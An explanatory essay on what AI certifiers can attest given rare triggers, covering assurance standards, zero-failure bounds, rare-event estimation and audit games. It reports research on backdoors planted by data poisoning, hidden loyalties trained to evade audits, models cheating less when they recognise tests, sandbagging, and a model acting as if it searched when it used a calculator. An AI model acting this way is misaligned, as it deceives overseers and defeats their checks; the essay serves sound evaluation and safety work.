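# What a certification can honestly attest about AI behaviour that appears only under rare triggers

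## What does a certificate say, and what is a rare trigger?

A certificate is a signed statement, by a body independent of both maker and buyer, that something meets stated requirements. Companies have long held certificates for quality management, food safety and information security. An AI model is harder to certify because a certifier can observe it on only a small sample of the inputs it will receive, and it may behave one way on almost all inputs but very differently under a particular condition, such as a phrase in the prompt, a date or a certain kind of user. Engineers call such a condition a trigger. If the sample doesn't contain the trigger, the test record will be clean regardless of how the model behaves when the trigger occurs in use.

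A coding assistant, an AI model that writes and edits software on request, might handle ten million requests a day. A certifier runs it once on each of 3,000 sampled tasks, sees no failure, and must now decide what to certify. Customers send 3,000 requests about every 26 seconds.

### The vocabulary of attestation and assurance

Engineers take their terms from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The object is whatever the requirements apply to, such as a product, process, service, claim, person or organisation. An audit is the gathering of relevant information about the object and an objective judgement of how far it meets requirements that existed before the audit began. A third party is a person or organisation that is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in using the object. An outside consultant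 who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still does first-party work.

Attestation comes after the audit, when someone decides that the evidence shows the object meets the requirements and issues a statement saying so. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition with its notes. The statement is a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if a third party does. The companion entry, Gaia-X's *Certification*, makes an exception for accreditation, which is the approval of certifiers. According to the notes, the statement is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. In the 2004 wording, which survives in Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), the statement "conveys the assurance" that the object meets the requirements; in the 2020 wording it "is intended to convey" it. The later wording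 seems more accurate, since a standards committee cannot determine what readers will conclude.

The ISO/IEC definitions of sampling, verification and validation matter especially for AI. Sampling covers selection by a procedure, by an automated system or by professional judgement, so "we tested a sample" can mean that the tester picked the cases by hand, and the phrase alone doesn't support a statistical claim. ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming that claims about past events and results are true, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A certifier can verify that 3,000 tasks ran without a failure last Tuesday, but can only validate a claim about how the assistant will behave next month, which means confirming that the claim is plausible.

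Accountants distinguish between two grades of assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial statements, separates them by engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states that the information meets the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk, and ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, says that assurance can never be absolute.

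Neither grade corresponds to a number. IAASB describes the level of assurance as "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification" and leaves it to professional judgement. Testing an AI model is unusual because a random sample does yield a number, but only for some of the claims a certifier might want to make. IAASB also allows an auditor to give conclusions at different grades on separate aspects of the same subject. A certifier of the coding assistant could therefore offer reasonable assurance about a failure rate and limited assurance, or none, about hidden behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a scale made for AI, called AI Assurance Levels, for outside assessments of the leading AI companies.

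Together, the two vocabularies give every certificate an object, criteria, evidence, a scope and a date. For the coding assistant, the object is one version of the model plus the instructions and tools the company ships with it. The criteria are a written list of what counts as a failure, such as inserting a security hole or deleting files without permission. The evidence is the 3,000 logs and the method of grading them. The scope is the range of programming languages, task types and settings the certifier sampled from. The date matters because an updated assistant is a different object.

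Readers tend to remember the word "certified" and forget the qualifications. The standard-setters evidently expect this, since much of what IAASB requires in a report is there to prevent over-reading. The report must disclose any significant inherent limitations of the measurement, warn readers where the criteria suit only one purpose, and include an informative summary of the work. A limited assurance report must also state that its assurance is "substantially lower" than a fuller engagement would have given. The word "certification" can itself confuse readers. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, the forum that coordinated accreditation bodies until it closed at the start of 2026, notes that people most often associate certification with standards for management systems, such as ISO 9001 for quality. That kind of certificate makes a process claim, about how a company runs its work,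 but a buyer can easily mistake it for an outcome claim, about how the product behaves.

### A trigger has two probabilities

Let T be the set of inputs on which the model switches to its other behaviour. An input is everything the model receives: the user's request, the operator's standing instructions, the files it can open, the date. Testers draw inputs from a test distribution, and users supply them from an operating distribution. T has a probability under each.

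- q_test is the probability that an input drawn for testing lies in T.
- q_use is the probability that an input arising in real use lies in T.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) relies on the same pair of distributions and gives two separate reasons why tests miss failures. One is scale, since evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. If q_test and q_use are both one in a million, the certifier of the coding assistant expects 0.003 triggered tasks among the 3,000, and 997 out of 1,000 such certifiers would never encounter T. In use, the assistant would meet the trigger about ten times a day.

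The other reason is that the test and real-use distributions differ, which can make the numbers much worse. Suppose T contains every request that involves a bank's private code, and that such requests make up one in a thousand in real use, or 10,000 a day. If the certifier built all the test tasks from public open-source projects, q_test is zero, and a test of three million such tasks would miss the trigger just as a test of 3,000 would. A difference in distributions can also help. If testers deliberately load their test set with known attacks and one task in ten falls in T, they will very probably find the trigger within the first few dozen tasks, even if it is vanishingly rare in use.

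q_use determines how often the trigger does harm, and q_test determines whether anyone learns of it before signing the certificate. A small q_use is tolerable, up to a point, if the trigger condition appears more often in tests than in use. A small q_test is dangerous whenever q_use is large enough to matter, and most dangerous when q_use is large, because the behaviour is then common and the certifier still doesn't know about it.

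The two probabilities can differ for ordinary reasons. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, observe that hand-written, synthetic or adversarial test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Jones and colleagues do not address this mismatch, because their forecasts assume that test and operating inputs come from the same distribution.

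Treating the triggers as a set T with a sharp boundary is a simplification. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same query can draw a safe answer a hundred times and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. They find many queries for which it is below 0.01 but not zero, including some attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model nearly always refuses. We can still define T by choosing a threshold and including every query whose elicitation probability exceeds it. The share of queries above the threshold, which they call the behaviour frequency, is then q. The model may still misbehave only some of the time on queries in T. If it does so at an average rate r, a single test shows a failure with probability q_test × r, so a tester can try a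 query from T and still see no failure.

### Four sources of behaviour that tests miss

The simplest source of a rare trigger is accident, where nobody intended the behaviour or chose where it appears. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that search for rare outputs, uses profanity and sudden switches of language as examples of unwanted behaviour that real models show. An accidental fault could make a coding assistant write its comments in the wrong language, or delete the wrong directory, once in a million requests. Varied sampling helps find such faults, since nobody designed them to avoid the test set. Searching still takes a lot of computation. No training method from earlier work in the benchmark beat a simple baseline, which samples until it has collected real examples of the behaviour and then trains a copy of the model on them. The searcher also has to know which behaviour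 to look for.

A backdoor is a trigger that someone deliberately put into a model, together with the behaviour it sets off. For example, an assistant might write sound code until a request contains a certain odd string, then start inserting security holes. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents in the initial training data are enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It also cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training, and in which training against the bad behaviour could hide it instead of removing it.

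Lamerton and Roger study hidden loyalties, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response, a hidden loyalty can respond to the meaning of a situation, and its builder need not choose the response in advance. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model, to encourage users towards political violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the conversation showed that the user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. In new conversations that met this condition, the models did so about 70% of the time. On ordinary chats, their outputs barely differed from those of the original models, so a certifier who tested only on ordinary chats would have seen almost no sign of the loyalty.

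Whoever plants a backdoor or a loyalty chooses T, and can choose it to escape testing. Lamerton and Roger deliberately narrowed T by training the model to refuse in near misses, which were conversations that resembled the trigger but lacked the right condition or named another politician. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without the near misses also misbehaved in 22% of test conversations that lacked the condition and in 19% of those about someone else. With the near misses, the figures fell to 1.5% and zero. This training removed the parts of T that a tester was most likely to hit by luck. If an opponent can guess the test distribution, drawing a larger sample from it helps very little.

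The last source is test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Here T is, roughly, every input that does not look like a test. If the model recognises tests well, q_test is close to zero while q_use is close to one, so the trigger is rare only in the certifier's tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single environment, and the author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

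Models can also behave worse in tests than in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may fit peralice's result better than it first appears to, since the added line both announced a test and said that it measured agent behaviour. Either way, we cannot assume that a rate measured in tests will hold in use.

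Reading the transcripts for signs that the model suspects a test is a weak remedy. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports UK government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed that awareness in 2.3% of interactions. Nobody need have chosen T in such a case, but the certifier is in much the same position as if somebody had, because the better a model distinguishes tests from use, the less of T any test can reach. The model itself counts as an opponent if it changes its behaviour in order to pass, and a fall from 34% to 7% does not settle whether it does.

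### Three sentences a certifier might sign

A certificate that says "We ran these tests" reports work done. Accountants call this kind of work "agreed-upon procedures", and the IAASB does not class it as assurance. The statement is true if the test logs are accurate and complete, even if the AI misbehaves under a trigger that is common in use. Readers have to work out for themselves what the tests imply about the AI's behaviour.

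A certifier can infer that "the failure rate is below x on inputs like these" if the test inputs are drawn at random from a distribution that the certificate describes, the certificate states a confidence level, and the grader catches failures when they happen. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, x is about one in a thousand at 95% confidence. Graders can miss failures, however. When AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counted cheating attempts by models under test, it told readers to treat the counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor might have missed some. Because the claim is limited to "inputs like these", it bounds q_test × r and gives no information about q_use unless the certifier has separate grounds for thinking that the test inputs resemble the real ones.

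"The model has no hidden behaviour" is a claim about every possible input. It does not follow from the other two claims at any sample size a certifier could realistically test, and evaluators do not normally test for it. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations sorts the usual claims into whether a model can do something, how well a safeguard holds up, and how models compare under equal conditions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets under known risks.

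The wording of limited assurance makes it easy to confuse the second sentence with the third. "Nothing has come to our attention" is as true after three clean tasks as after 3,000, which is why IAASB requires a summary of the work beside it. Under IAASB's rules, an auditor who cannot get enough suitable evidence for a conclusion must qualify it, disclaim it, or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement. A certifier who followed that rule and had only the 3,000 tasks as evidence would have to refuse to sign the third sentence.

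## How much can a clean test record show?

A clean test record puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate, which can be calculated from the number of tests. Let p be the probability that a task drawn at random from the test distribution produces a failure that the grader catches. One task comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independently drawn tasks all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n.

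The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate p at which n trials would all be clean 5% of the time. We set (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that a tester needs 299 clean prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1%. The rule of three slightly overestimates the bound in small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components and an exact upper limit of 13.9%, where the rule of three would give 15%.

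The coding assistant's certifier has 3,000 clean tasks, so the bound on the failure rate is 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand. At ten million requests a day, a rate just under that bound would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a day compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
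| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

As a rough guide, a certifier who wants to promise less than one expected failure over some period needs about three clean tests for every request users will send in that period.

The 95% confidence level describes the testing method, not this particular assistant. If certifiers tested many assistants that all failed once in a thousand requests, about one in 20 would complete 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate doubles to about 0.2%, or 20,000 failures in 10 million requests a day.

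Now suppose the assistant has a trigger that occurs in one request in 50 million, in testing and in use alike, and that always sets off the bad behaviour. A test of 3,000 tasks has a chance of about 0.006% (3,000 divided by 50 million) of including it. Users send 3.65 billion requests a year, so the trigger occurs in use about 73 times a year, or once every five days. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger, a certifier would need to run about 150 million tasks.

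A clean record can still be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur measures its strength by dividing the probability that a model with a given failure rate produces a clean record by the probability that a model failing half as often does. For 3,000 clean tasks, the ratio is 0.22 when the two rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, so the record favours the lower rate by more than four to one. When the rates are one in 50 million and one in 100 million, the ratio is 0.99997, so the record hardly favours either.

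For a budget of 100,000 independent tests, Kaur puts the boundary at about 1.4 failures in 100,000. Below that rate, a clean record shifts the odds between a given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. At the boundary, the coding assistant would fail about 140 times a day. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

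Using a more discriminating test is another way across the boundary, besides running more tests. Kaur gives an example, with invented figures, of a red-team campaign (a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour) that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign of that kind provides as much evidence as about 4,400 passive prompts. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both provides none, however high its success rate. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can build such a discriminating campaign for a hidden trigger.

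### From a clean past to a clean future

A buyer mostly wants to know how long the assistant will go on working, and a bound on a rate answers that only indirectly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took up the buyer's question for software in aircraft, railways and industrial plants. They assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and they describe an observer's beliefs about that rate by a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After a failure-free period t0, the probability of a further failure-free period t is

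((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a.

For an observer who starts with no belief about the failure rate, the expression reduces to t0 / (t0 + t). Setting t equal to t0 gives one half, so a system that has run without failure for some period has even odds of running that long again. This observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to expect even odds of a billion more.

After an AI completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, an observer with no prior belief about its failure rate should give even odds that it will fail within the next 3,000 requests. If customers send 10 million requests a day, those 3,000 arrive in about 26 seconds, and the chance of a whole day without a failure is 3,000 divided by 10,003,000, or 0.03%.

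Most people would expect better from a commercial product, and they may well be right, but that confidence comes from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who is willing to test for 1,000 hours and wants to end up with a median time to failure of a million hours. That observer essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this Bayesian calculation, but they note that the classical bounds usually agree with it to within a factor of ten.

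The gamma curve gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero, so it excludes the possibility that a model has no trigger. Allowing for that possibility doesn't help much. Suppose the certifier begins 90% sure that the assistant has no hidden trigger, and believes that any trigger would occur in one request in 50 million. After 3,000 clean tasks, the certifier should be 90.0005% sure. Littlewood and Strigini also consider a maker's record on earlier products, which might justify a strong starting belief, but that record is evidence about the maker's process rather than the assistant itself.

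If testing reveals a failure, the maker will want to fix it and carry on, but the clean record then starts again from the fix. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, so the tester needs a long failure-free run to trust the repaired program. They also show diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the mean had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find.

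### A million years of testing, and what AI changes

The demand for extreme reliability came from aviation, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated what a similar measurement would take. They start from the same formula as above, written as the probability of at least one failure in n inputs, 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an expected 1.14 million years for the first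 failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait an expected 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

Much of that time is needed because flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second and has to run for hours, so each hour of required reliability contains tens of thousands of chances to fail. Butler and Finelli also calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. They excluded such systems because those are not real-time systems.

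A coding assistant is much closer to the slow system. Its requests are largely separate, and the company can run as many copies as it has chips for. The 150 million tasks needed to find the one-in-50-million trigger equal 15 days of the assistant's ordinary traffic. A large company could afford that, but an outside certifier probably could not. Testing for a rate of one in a billion requests would take three billion clean tasks, or 300 days of traffic, which is expensive but far less than a million years.

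Butler and Finelli mention in passing that somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct, and for AI this becomes the main burden of testing. If a programmer needs ten minutes to check a piece of code for security holes, 3,000 tasks take 500 hours and 150 million take 25 million hours, or about 12,500 working years. Testers therefore use other models as graders, but when failures are rare, even a small error rate in a grader produces far more false alarms than there are real failures. If a grader wrongly flags one clean answer in 10,000, it will raise 15,000 false alarms among 150 million answers that contain about three real failures. Raising the grader's threshold for flagging an answer reduces the false alarms, but the grader may then miss the three real failures.

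A clean test record also shows less when testing differs from use, and OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements of how well the two match. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the counts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

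The method removes most of the cues that a model might use to recognise a test. A detector model classed 98.9% to 100% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations, and the simulated conversations scored close to the real ones. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, where Williams and colleagues had fixed their hypotheses in advance, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release.

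Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. At the coding assistant's volume, a certifier relying on that prediction would have promised 170 incidents a day, and users would have had 3,520. The users' conversations had not changed much. The researchers trace the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, and they estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An assistant that edits files and calls tools is especially hard to simulate. But in a separate trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, they gave a simulator the original code and records of past tool calls, and a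 model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one did no better than chance.

An independent certifier also lacks the real traffic, which only the developer holds. Williams and colleagues got an average error of 2.44-fold using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private data. The public data is good enough for a rough estimate of how often a common chatbot failure occurs, but they have not tested public data on coding agents.

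Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare failure if it includes too few conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Several research groups have tried to estimate such rates without waiting for the behaviour to appear. Wu and Hilton (2024) defined this problem for small language models and called it low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare for ordinary sampling to measure. Sampling would almost always return a count of zero whether the true probability was 10^-10 or 10^-20, so it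 can't distinguish between them.

One of the two approaches compared is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the failure is more common, then corrects for the difference. Suppose that requests to delete files make up one in 10,000 of the coding assistant's real tasks, and the certifier makes them half of the test. The test then contains 5,000 times too many of these requests, so each failure on one counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Three failures in 3,000 tasks would give an estimated rate of 3/3,000 ÷ 5,000, or one in five million, which means two failures a day. With ordinary sampling, it would take about 15 million tasks to find three failures. The correction is exact if the certifier knows both distributions and the new one covers every input on which the model can fail.

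The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations instead of looking for failing inputs. Activations are the numbers that the model's internal layers compute on the way to an output. Wu and Hilton record them for a random sample of inputs, split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, and combine every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into over four billion synthetic ones, and Wu and Hilton count how many of those would produce the rare output. The method assumes that the uncorrelated parts are independent, which they may not be.

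The experiments used models of one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model, and the rare output was always a single token, a word or fragment of a word. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about four billion samples. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two. But importance sampling works only if the search finds failing inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest targets the search often finds none, and the resulting estimate is exactly zero.

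Parulekar and Liu replace the search with splitting, an older technique for rare events that breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. If one input in ten gets part of the way to a failure, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for six stages, the failure has a probability of one in a million, but a tester can measure each stage with a modest sample. At each stage, the method discards the inputs that fell short and makes variations on the rest. They apply it to the activations of small models and find it less biased than recombination, although recombination's tendency to overestimate may suit a cautious auditor.

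In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with only black-box access. They study wasteful behaviour such as extremely long answers, where each stage is a longer output, and obtain estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from a synthetic distribution built from another model's vocabulary. They warn that the resulting probabilities compare models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

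Accidental failures also tend to cluster around particular values, which a tester can exploit. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. With other models, a single value accounted for 81% of failures in one case and 86% in another. Their method starts with a small sample, shifts later sampling towards the values that appeared in failures, and corrects for the shift. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. If a batch contains no failures, the method leaves the sampling unchanged. Kim and colleagues also excluded combinations of model and problem in which they saw too few failures to study.

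These methods look for the inputs on which a model fails, but a model can also fail rarely on an input that testers already have. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once, and to 74% at least once when asked 10,000 times. To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make a less safe version, sample from that version, and weight each answer to correct for how much less probable it would have been from the original. They can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. The method requires white-box access and a reliable grader. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language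 Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from the original model and keeps shifting computation towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, asked in February 2025 whether a small test without failures could predict failures in a much larger deployment. Their forecast starts from the elicitation probability of each test query, which is the chance that the query produces the failure being tested for. A query that passed may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the difference is informative even though both queries count as clean.

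1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and note for each what fraction of the test queries scored at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of those fractions.
5. Extend the line to the fraction that matters in use, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

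A test of 1,000 queries may produce no failures even if the worst query has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and the tenth worst has one of one in 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can draw the line through those two points alone. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities are −6.9 and −9.2, so making the sample ten times larger multiplies the logarithm by about three quarters. If the line continues, the worst query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, the worst in 100,000 about 2%, and the worst in ten million, a day's traffic for the coding assistant, about 11%.

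The straight line has some theoretical support. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values in samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel case, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They then test the assumption by experiment.

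For the main experiment, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, aimed at extracting harmful information. To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of all harmful answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

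Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a certifier, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated 72% of the time. Since the forecast depends on only ten queries, a different test set from the same source can change it considerably. A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

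Angell and colleagues later removed the reliance on a fixed sentence by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They applied extreme value theory to these estimates and predicted the worst risks among unseen queries fairly accurately, though those queries were rewordings drawn from the same pool. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 test tasks to a day of the coding assistant's traffic would span four, and a forecast to a year of traffic would span between six and seven.

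### Why a password defeats the forecast

The zero-failure bound requires independent draws but makes no assumption about where the failures lie. It holds even if they are concentrated in one fraction of the tasks, because each random draw has the same chance of landing there. Testing groups of related tasks can weaken the evidence, however. If the certifier made the 3,000 tasks by writing 100 variations on each of 30 software projects, and the assistant's failures depend on the project, then the tests provide little more evidence than 30 draws, and the bound is nearer 10% than 0.1%. Kaur considers a worse case, in which a model infers that it is under test and adopts one policy for the whole evaluation. Every result then depends on that single choice, so adding more tasks reveals nothing beyond it.

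For the bound to hold in real use, the test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Jones and colleagues add that people who misuse models may change their queries in response to the model's behaviour.

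Extrapolation's third assumption is that the tail is smooth, so that the worst queries in a small sample resemble the even worse ones in a large sample. Accidental failures often meet this assumption. A model that is bad at multiplying by 2/7 will get some of these problems wrong every time and others only occasionally, so its elicitation probabilities will be spread over many values, and the high ones in a small test will help predict the higher ones in a larger test. But the assumption can fail for accidents too. When Angell and colleagues reworded one harmful question to the model Phi-4 without changing its meaning, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They conclude that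 people validating software cannot rely on continuity, because specific combinations of events cause failures, rather than a gradual build-up of stress.

Suppose somebody has trained the coding assistant to insert a security hole whenever a request contains a particular string of 12 random lower-case letters and digits. There are about 4.7 billion billion such strings, so a tester trying ten million a day would need more than a billion years to try them all. In the simplest case, where only the exact string works, the assistant behaves on every other request just as it would have without the extra training. The ten highest scores then reflect its ordinary mistakes. Jones and colleagues' line may forecast those mistakes well, but a certifier would draw the same line for a copy of the assistant without that training.

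The other estimation methods also fail on such a trigger. Splitting relies on detecting partial progress towards a failure, but a string with 11 correct characters gets the tester no closer than a string with none. Kim and colleagues' method needs a first failure to learn from. Angell and colleagues' method measures the risk of a query the tester already has, so the tester would need to have the password.

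Wu and Hilton describe a case in which a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A similar calculation for the password would give each random string a one in 4.7 billion billion chance of matching it. That figure would be correct but wouldn't help a buyer, because the person who knows the password does not send random strings. That person decides q_use, and could leave the trigger alone for a year and then use it a thousand times in an afternoon.

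Some deliberate triggers fall between accidental triggers and passwords. Lamerton and Roger built hidden loyalties that respond to the meaning of a conversation, so conversations that nearly met the condition might have shown raised elicitation probabilities from which a forecaster could extrapolate. But they also trained on near misses, which removed most of that warning. The clean 3,000-task record and the bound derived from it would be the same with or without that training.

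Wu and Hilton suggest a way to assess a model that behaves well only when it classifies its input as part of training. An evaluator would build an input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything that could arise in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under it. The estimator would have to work without finding a failing input and handle long sequences of actions. Only one of Wu and Hilton's two methods needs no failing input. It has so far handled only single tokens in models of up to four layers, and it was less accurate than the other method.

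## How often do testers find a behaviour that was hidden on purpose?

An auditor who asks leading questions, plays different characters or follows up odd answers might find a trigger that 150 million random tasks would miss. To test this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and then send auditors to look for it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count the successes, which nobody can do for a commercial model.

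In an audit game, builders plant a behaviour in a model and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark made of models with hidden behaviours, recounts two such games with opposite results. In the first, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams, with differing amounts of access, found that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored it. According to Lamerton and Roger, tools for reading the model's internal activity could recover this aim, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. In the second game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do worse on tests than they could.

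### Guessing whom a model favours

Lamerton and Roger's own audits varied how much the auditor knew. Their three loyal models, which misbehaved in about 70% of triggering conversations, had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The auditor worked at one of five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can also be secretly loyal to somebody.
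3. The auditor knows the condition that sets off the loyalty, but not whom it serves.
4. The auditor knows whom it serves, but not the condition.
5. The auditor knows both.

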